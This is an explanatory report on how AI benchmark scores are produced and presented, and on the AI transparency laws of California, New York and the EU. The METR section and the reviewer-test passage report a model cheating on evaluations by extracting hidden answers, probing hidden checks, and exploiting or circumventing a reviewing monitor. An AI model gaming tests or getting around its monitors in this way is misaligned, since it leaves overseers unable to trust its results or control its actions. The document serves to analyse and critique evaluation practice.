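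Crossing a risk threshold is expensive because it brings additional safety measures. After Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI isolated its development more strictly, encrypted the checkpoints and required models to pass an alignment test before staff could use them, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It also monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Developers therefore have a financial reason to prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities and high scores on nearly all other tests.

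### The best a model can do and what it usually does

A test for dangerous capabilities is meant to find the most a model can do, because an attacker can choose the highest effort setting, add tools and keep trying, and may need to succeed only once. If the test understates the model's ability, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. By contrast, a customer who uses a model to answer a thousand emails wants to know how often it gets one right at the setting they can afford.

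In the August card, OpenAI ran the capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound on what the models could do. It ran the safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest settings available to users, because those account for the vast majority of use. OpenAI warns that the capability scores still represent a lower bound, since better prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out abilities that its testers missed.

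The scoring rule can widen the difference. In OpenAI's "cyber range" exercises, a model tries to break into a simulated network 16 times and passes the scenario if it succeeds at least once. A model that succeeded in 10% of attempts would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). This rule suits a test of whether an attack is possible, but the 10% figure would be more useful to a company that wants to use the same model to test its own defences.

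Some tests of dangerous capabilities measure reliability. On CVE-Bench, in which models attack web applications, OpenAI averages results over three attempts, partly because an attacker who needs many tries is easier to detect. Luna fell below the test's threshold for High and Sol passed it, but OpenAI still treats both models as High in cybersecurity.

### Competition

Benchmark results make a developer's pitch for a model believable. Developers rarely state commercial motives in their cards, but the way they present scores makes those motives fairly plain. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. The benchmark data OpenAI published with the model showed it performing markedly better than OpenAI's earlier models and those of competitors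 such as Anthropic. Anthropic's presentation of Opus 5 was just as commercial. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic pitched the model as equal to or better than Fable 5 on many practical tasks, while being faster and costing half as much.

There is less direct evidence about investors and staff. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview compared the model with its rivals when Anthropic had no general release planned, so the main purpose can't have been to win ordinary customers for that model. The comparison supported Anthropic's argument that the model was too capable to release widely, but investors, and researchers deciding where to work, could also see from it which company was ahead. Nolan's article appeared in Fortune, a business magazine, and such coverage brings benchmark claims to people who don't read system cards.

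One argument for publishing benchmark results is that customers need something to compare, and common benchmarks are better than slogans. In the August card, Luna scored 53.3 and Sol 55.0 on HealthBench, the public test of health answers, after the adjustment for length. On the version for clinicians' questions, Luna scored 44.1 and Sol 54.0. A company building a tool for patients might reasonably choose Luna, the smaller model, while a hospital would have a reason to pay for Sol. A claim that both models are "good at health" would not have given either buyer this information.

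This defence is strongest when one developer compares its own models under the same conditions, as OpenAI did here. It is weaker for comparisons between companies, because the company that publishes the table has an interest in the result and may have tested its rivals' models differently. A commercial motive is a reason to check how the developer obtained a score, but it doesn't prove the score wrong, since the same score can both advertise a model and help customers choose.

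### What California and New York require

The California law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Catastrophic risk means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer can meet these requirements by including all this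 information in a system card.

SB 53 does not require scores for mathematics, coding or office work, so the figures that lead most launch posts are voluntary. Even for dangerous abilities, it requires only summaries, and does not specify which tests developers must run or whether they must report percentages. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

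Whether a limited preview triggers the duty depends on its purpose. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. There is no minimum number of users, and no exception for models with "preview" or "experimental" in their names. Giving a preview to a small group of customers for their own work would therefore seem to count as deployment, but giving it to a team invited to look for faults would not. In many real previews, customers both use the model and send feedback, so it is arguable which purpose is primary.

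Under SB 53, a changed model needs a new report if the developer has "substantially modified" it, but the law doesn't define that phrase. Instead, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a change is big enough. OpenAI published a new card for the August versions of GPT-5.6, which have the same name as the July versions that Codex continued to use, but another company could set a different threshold under the law.

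Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, as are the reports developers must file on critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed the internal-use assessments from the public requirements while amending the bill, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

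The ban on false statements is narrow. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not misstate its compliance with its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Lawmakers added that exemption during the amendments and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. A company could break this law by hiding a high score on a bioweapons test, but probably not by inflating a mathematics score. General consumer law might apply to the inflated score.

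Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote the act to closely match California's SB 53. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

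The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of "deploy", public report and rule on substantial modification as California's law, but is stricter in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also receives the confidential reports.

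### The European Code of Practice

The EU's approach gives the regulator more information and the public less. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents a voluntary code that providers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta is not on the list of signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

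AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers documentation for all general-purpose models. Providers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request and, within 14 days, to companies that build on the model. The code only recommends making it public, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put their most advanced models on the market. The report must explain how the provider identified, analysed and reduced the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as a duty that continues throughout a model's life. European officials may therefore hold results that never appear in a public system card.

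The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, require access to a model or order a recall.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

Before these laws took effect, developers could publish a card late or not at all. In March 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with strong benchmark results, and it published the model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said that it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a card, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, then said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published the card in August.

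California's legislators had this problem in mind when they passed SB 53 that September. They wrote in the law's findings that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", although they named no company. SB 53 would have addressed some of these cases better than others. Google's explanation would probably fail today, because any model the public can use counts as deployed, whatever its label. OpenAI's might succeed, since the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used. A six-week delay like xAI's would be a violation if the model was above that limit.

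### Disputes since SB 53 took effect

The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex and began within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and according to Nolan, the framework calls for protections at that level in case a model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

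OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

The argument centred on test results. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that its internal experts agreed, but conceded that it has no definitive test of this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It treated those scores, which would have helped to sell the earlier model, as evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex needed stronger safeguards.

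OpenAI's position on the wording is also awkward because it published the clarification with the model. If the clarification materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. If it changed nothing, the question is whether the original text already meant what OpenAI says it did. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation.

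California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since opened an investigation into OpenAI over its AI agents' breach of Hugging Face. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, quotes him as watching whether the industry complies with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He also has a binding agreement with OpenAI from its restructuring that includes security commitments, so it is unclear whether SB 53 will play any part. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that his office is hiring more specialists for an AI oversight programme.

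The breach has revived an older argument about who should check developers' claims. Calvin told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 1047, a stronger California bill that failed in 2024, could have led to mandatory audits. SB 53 does not require audits. A large developer must report how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but as the law is worded, it could comply by reporting that none did.

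## How a benchmark score is produced and what changes it

Because audits aren't mandatory, readers usually have only the developer's account of how it obtained a score. That account matters because the same model can get very different results on the same benchmark depending on how it is tested. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games in one harness and 99.9% in another. For every score, a tester makes about eight choices that can affect the result, such as which harness to use, and a typical card discloses only some of them.

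### One score from start to finish

OpenAI followed the usual steps to produce Astra's score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' questions. It chose a checkpoint, a reasoning effort and a harness, and decided whether the model could use tools such as web search. It also had to decide how many times to ask each question, because a model can answer differently each time. The benchmark supplied the tasks and the criteria for a good answer.

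On this benchmark, an AI model then graded the answers against the criteria. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.4, one of its older models, as the grader when it measured the scores of rival Claude models. Astra's average grade was 68.2 out of 100.

Next came the adjustment for length. At 1.47 points per 500 characters above 2,000, Astra's average of 3,185 characters cost it about 3.5 points:

(3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 × 1.47 ≈ 3.5

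68.2 − 3.5 = 64.7

GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were slightly longer, at 3,228 characters, and its score fell by 3.6 points. Astra's lead over Sol therefore grew only from 4.1 points to 4.2.

Astra ranks first on the original HealthBench only because scores are adjusted for answer length. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before the adjustment, the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters, so its score fell to 56.5, while Astra's averaged 1,760, so its score rose to 58.3.

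The length penalty deducts as much for a useful warning as for padding of the same length, and OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers are sometimes better. The models aren't told about the penalty. OpenAI reports the raw score and average length next to each adjusted score, so readers who dislike the penalty can use the raw score instead.

The last step is publication. The score is 64.7 in the corrected system card and still 63.4 in the launch post.

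The whole process can be written as a function:

answer = model(checkpoint, effort, harness, tools, task)

score = adjustment(average of grade(answer) over all tasks and attempts)

Comparing two scores isolates the difference between the models only if everything except the checkpoint is the same. This is hard to arrange across companies because, for instance, "high" effort at OpenAI may not mean the same amount of computation as "high" effort at Anthropic.

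Cards normally name the benchmark and often give its version. They are less consistent about the other choices, as OpenAI's documents for Astra show:

| Choice | What OpenAI discloses for Astra |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The model's name, but for most tests not which saved state |
| Reasoning effort | A general note that launch scores are the maximum at any effort, but not which setting produced each one |
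| Harness | Mainly departures from the usual setup |
| Tools | Sometimes in the benchmark's label, such as "no tools" |
| Task set | Usually the name, and for some benchmarks the version or subset |
| Attempts | Only for some tests |
| Grader | Only for some tests |
| Adjustment | The full formula for HealthBench |

OpenAI's descriptions of its private tests can leave out basic facts. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked in Astra's system card for the method behind an internal hallucination benchmark and found that it "doesn't even include the number of test items", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Without that number, a reader can't tell how much of a difference between two models' scores might be due to chance.

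### The harness

The 62.7% and 99.9% both come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on whether the model finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

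ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
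|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter and effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. The effort setting made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter.

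Runs at higher effort levels also tended to cost less overall, probably because a model that understands a game quickly makes fewer moves and so needs fewer rounds of computation. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run for each result. This might partly explain why Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort in the Standard harness. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more, and ARC Prize's page on Astra gives no reason for the exception.

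OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why the harness matters so much by examining how GPT-5.6 Sol played the games. After every action, the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

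OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning between turns and had the model summarise the history when it grew too long, a technique known as compaction. Sol scored 38.3% on the benchmark's public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The launch post for Astra compares its score of 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. Sol's score comes from the Standard harness, where Astra scores 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score, but the gap is 55 points instead of 92. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%.

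Comparing both models with OpenAI's settings would be just as fair, but no exact comparison is available because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Astra's scores come from a "semi-private" set that ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize expects the public games to be harder for models, yet Sol scored higher on them in the official harness (13.3%, against 7.8% on the semi-private set). A rough estimate based on the 38.3% is that Astra would lead by around 60 points with the adapter too.

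ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what the test should measure. ARC Prize wants to compare models under identical conditions and thinks that a truly general AI should manage with only its own notes. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and that its products do so, so the official harness handicaps the models in a way that ordinary use does not.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has partly accepted OpenAI's argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies.

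An earlier experiment with Duke University shows why Chollet excludes purpose-built harnesses. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% score came from the harness designers. Unlike that harness, OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games.

The same harness can also lower some models' scores more than others'. For example, deleting a model's earlier reasoning does more harm if the model relies on it. It is also disputed whether ARC Prize reached OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the Standard harness understated the performance of OpenAI's models relative to Claude. The adapter result is the better guide for someone who plans to use Astra in Codex, while the Standard result is better,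 though imperfect, for comparing Astra with its rivals.

Tools can change the test even more. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built new software for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving guards. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

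### Limits and repeated attempts

A harness also limits how long the model can work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states the limits in the prompt. The model can reason and run Python code until it has used 660,000 tokens, and must then submit an answer. At a million tokens the conversation ends, and a model that has not answered gets no point. A model could therefore fail a problem that it would have solved with a larger token budget.

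OpenAI's private version of ExploitBench, which has 20 recent browser flaws and allows 300 turns, shows how much a turn limit can affect a score. Sol scored 5.5% in the launch table. OpenAI calls this figure "an artifact" of the turn limit and says that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. TNW adds that the higher score reflects a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol. By contrast, OpenAI says that removing a six-hour limit on ExploitGym, a related benchmark, had little impact for Astra and Sol because both models are fast.

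A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how the tester combines them. On SRE-Bench, in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four for Sol. Astra leads by 32 points when both models get one attempt and by 31 when both get four, but comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score gives a gap of 43 points.

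On SRE-Bench, repeated attempts also don't help equally on every task. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve about 96% of them within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴ ≈ 0.96). It solved only 68.7%, so many of its failures must be on tasks it rarely or never solves. A customer who can check results and retry would gain less from extra attempts than the single-attempt score suggests.

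### What counts as a success

The grading rule can affect a score even when the model's answers stay the same. METR (2026) found an extreme case when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running.

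Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case, Sol put code in an intermediate submission that revealed information about the hidden checks on its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

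| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for a customer, who wants working software and not a program that fools the tests. But the rule can understate what a model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Counting these attempts as successes can overstate it, because the model gets credit for finding a hole in the test instead of for the skill METR wants to measure.

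Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The amount of cheating may also depend on the wording of the prompts and tasks, so the choice of harness affects this result too.

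METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Developers make similar decisions about their own tests. In the Astra card's test with a reviewing model, Sol had a 5% failure rate, nearly all of it from retrying a blocked command in similar form. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited a weakness in the reviewer's setup. The launch post gives Sol a rate of 0.29% on an "internal circumvention benchmark", which appears to be the same test with only the more serious failures counted. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who saw only the launch post would think that Sol almost never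 tried to get around a refusal.

### The task set

If a benchmark's own answers are wrong, its scores will be misleading even when the tester is careful and the grading rule is sensible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had experts review every problem in FrontierMath. A second review of a random sample still suggested that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors, a rate Epoch AI described as comparable to that of other major benchmarks.

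That estimate was far too low. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flagged errors, Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. It corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and 12 in Tier 4, the hardest, and removed 5 from the easier tiers and 7 from Tier 4. In total, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

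Errors like these limit the score even a perfect model can get. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. If all 19 had wrong reference answers, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%. Some of the errors may have been less serious, so the real limit was probably higher.

The correction also makes older scores a poor baseline. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a digital agency's blog, reports that all models' scores rose while their ranking stayed broadly the same. Anyone comparing a model's score from before June with a newer model's score from after June would therefore mistake some of the increase caused by the correction for progress in AI.

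Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which OpenAI rounds to 98% at the top of its launch post, comes from the corrected version. Epoch has made two of the 43 remaining problems public and normally scores models on the other 41. Astra's result matches 40 correct answers out of 41, and Claude Fable 5's 87.8% matches 36, so the ten-point gap is four problems. OpenAI also helped fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is another reason to look for results that Epoch obtained itself.

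Developers sometimes change a benchmark's task set, which can affect comparisons. OpenAI's launch table uses a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works without the internet. Its scores for the Claude models come from the benchmark's official settings rather than the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic used in the Fable 5.1 card. But on BenchCAD, the Claude scores were produced with three modifications that Anthropic describes in that card. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it made the same modifications for Astra, so Astra's lead of 95.9% to 84.3% over Fable 5.1 may partly reflect a different test.

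### The best score at any effort

OpenAI notes under its launch tables that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Where it tested a model at several effort settings, the tables contain only the best result. This is useful for seeing how well the model can do when cost and time don't matter, but someone who uses a cheaper setting may get a much worse result. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra's best score was more than three times its score at low effort.

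Choosing the maximum also favours lucky runs. According to TNW, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. Suppose a model is equally good at six effort settings and chance typically moves each score by two points (the standard error). The highest of the six scores will then be about 2.5 points too high on average. If OpenAI tests one model at six settings and a rival at two, the first model gets a larger boost.

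Five of Astra's six scores with the Provider Adapter are between 98.0% and 99.9%, and the highest came from high effort instead of the two stronger settings. Each score comes from a single run, so there is little reason to think that Astra plays better at high effort than at maximum. OpenAI published the 99.9%, although a draft it sent to journalists had the maximum-effort score of 98.6%. The average across all six settings is 98.3%. Choosing the highest score makes little difference here because all the scores are so high, but on a harder benchmark it could add two or three points and decide which model comes first.

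The rule is also unclear for tests in which a lower score is better. In OpenAI's test of cheating on hacking tasks, the launch post lists Sol's rate of attacking the planted service as 48.2%, while the system card lists it as 55.4% at maximum effort. If both figures come from the same version of the test, the launch post's figure isn't the highest rate across effort levels. OpenAI may have reported Sol's best result, which would be the lowest rate, but the note under the tables doesn't make this clear.

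## When the released model differs from the one previewed

Two scores can also differ because the model itself has changed. A developer may preview a model months before its general release and keep training it in the meantime, or may release a version that is cheaper to run. The best-documented case is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. The released model scored far lower than the preview on two well-known benchmarks.

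### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI presented o3 on December 20, 2024. ARC Prize joined the presentation because it had tested the model on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of its benchmark. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but the scores of OpenAI's GPT models had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

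At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the preview at two levels of computation. In the first, the model made six attempts at each of 100 semi-private tasks and scored 75.7%. In the second, it made 1,024 attempts at each task, used about 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%. ARC Prize estimates that the first run cost $26 per task and the second $4,560, based on the price of a later model, o3-pro. It had paid people about $5 per task.

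Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt (33.5 million tokens over 600 attempts, and 5.7 billion over 102,400). The extra 12 points therefore came from making more attempts, not from longer reasoning on each one. Outsiders could only guess how the system turned a thousand attempts into one answer.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since those tasks exist for practice. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

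OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Six days later, ARC Prize published its results for the released model in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025):

| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| December preview | 1,024 attempts per task | 87.5% |
| December preview | 6 attempts per task | 75.7% |
| April release | Low effort | 41% |
| April release | Medium effort | 53% |
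| April release | High effort | No valid score |

At medium effort, the released model returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, still well below the score from the preview's cheaper run.

At high effort, the model usually failed to respond or ran out of time. It answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warns against using the 82% figure, even though it looks like a match for the preview, because the answers that came back first were more often correct and the missing tasks tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. The model solved about 30 tasks, so its score on the full set could have been from about 30%, if it had failed all 63 unanswered tasks, to about 93%, if it had solved them all.

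OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize lists five differences:

- The released o3 is a different model from the preview.
- It accepts images, whereas the preview handled only text.
- Customers can't get the amount of computation that the preview used.
- OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC-AGI tasks, though it had probably seen some of them, because they are public.
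- OpenAI tuned it for chat and other products.

At least three of these differences could have lowered the score, and the published results don't show how much each one contributed. Computation probably mattered. ARC Prize reports about 4,400 results for two models at three settings on 740 tasks, or about one run per task for each model and setting, while even the cheaper preview run had six attempts per task. The training tasks may have mattered too. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the preview with a single attempt per task, but customers have never had access to it.

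The December result was still evidence of real progress. ARC Prize called o3 at medium effort the strongest publicly available model it had tested, and noted that comparable systems had tended to level off at around 30%. But a company that read about the 75.7% score in December and bought o3 in April got a model whose best valid score was 53%. OpenAI called both models o3, and ARC Prize calls the earlier one "o3-preview" to tell them apart.

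### o3 on FrontierMath

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI also said at the December presentation that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, at a time when most rival models solved about 2% of the problems. *Nobody's Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, qualified the figure on the livestream, saying that o3 could pass 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computation for each answer.

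OpenAI's chart had a second, darker bar for o3, at about 7%. OpenAI didn't explain the difference between the two bars. The lower one was probably the result with a single attempt at each problem. Most coverage repeated only the higher figure.

Epoch AI tested the released model and reported a score of about 10% on April 18, 2025, two days after the release. Epoch gave three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness or more computation, and it had probably tested on a set of 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch used 290 from February 2025.

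The change of problems can't explain the whole gap, provided that the newer set kept the older problems. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 solved. A model that solved the same 45 and failed all 110 of the new ones would still have scored 15.5%:

45 ÷ 290 ≈ 0.155

The 7% figure is much closer to Epoch's result. If it represents a single attempt, the preview under ordinary conditions was no better at these problems than the released model, and most of the headline score came from extra computation. But on ARC-AGI-1, the preview scored far higher than the released model even in its lower-compute run, though that run used six attempts and the preview had been trained on similar tasks.

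Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost, speed and general use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI released a smaller and cheaper model, o4-mini, at the same time, and it scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch's test. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) also ranks the older o3-mini above o3. A model can evidently be cheap to run and still do better than o3 did, so a reader would want to know what OpenAI changed.

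It is also unclear what tools the preview could use. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares the preview's score with that of o3-mini at high effort with the ability to run Python code. The two scores were close, and the preview may well have had a similar tool. If so, the tool accounted for part of the 25%, and a fair test of the released model would need to include one.

Some people also doubted the December score because of OpenAI's part in creating FrontierMath. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) described the affair as "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" because that part had only just become public. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the details. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission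 to disclose any of this and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but according to The Decoder, he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems. Access to the solutions would have inflated the score only if OpenAI had used them to train or tune the model, and neither Epoch nor Glazer suggested that it had. Still, OpenAI had run the December test itself, on problems it owned, with a model nobody else could use. Epoch's test of the released model could not show whether the December score was right.

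### The checkpoints in the o1 card

The scores OpenAI published for o3 in December made the model look stronger than the version the company later sold. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published scores for o1 that probably made that model look weaker than it was.

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 on December 5 with a system card. In the card, OpenAI (2024) reported lower scores for o1 than for o1-preview on several tests of dangerous capabilities. The tests included hacking challenges from competitions, with 12 attempts at each challenge, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software for a model to fix.

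| Test | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, university level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.3% | 40.9% |

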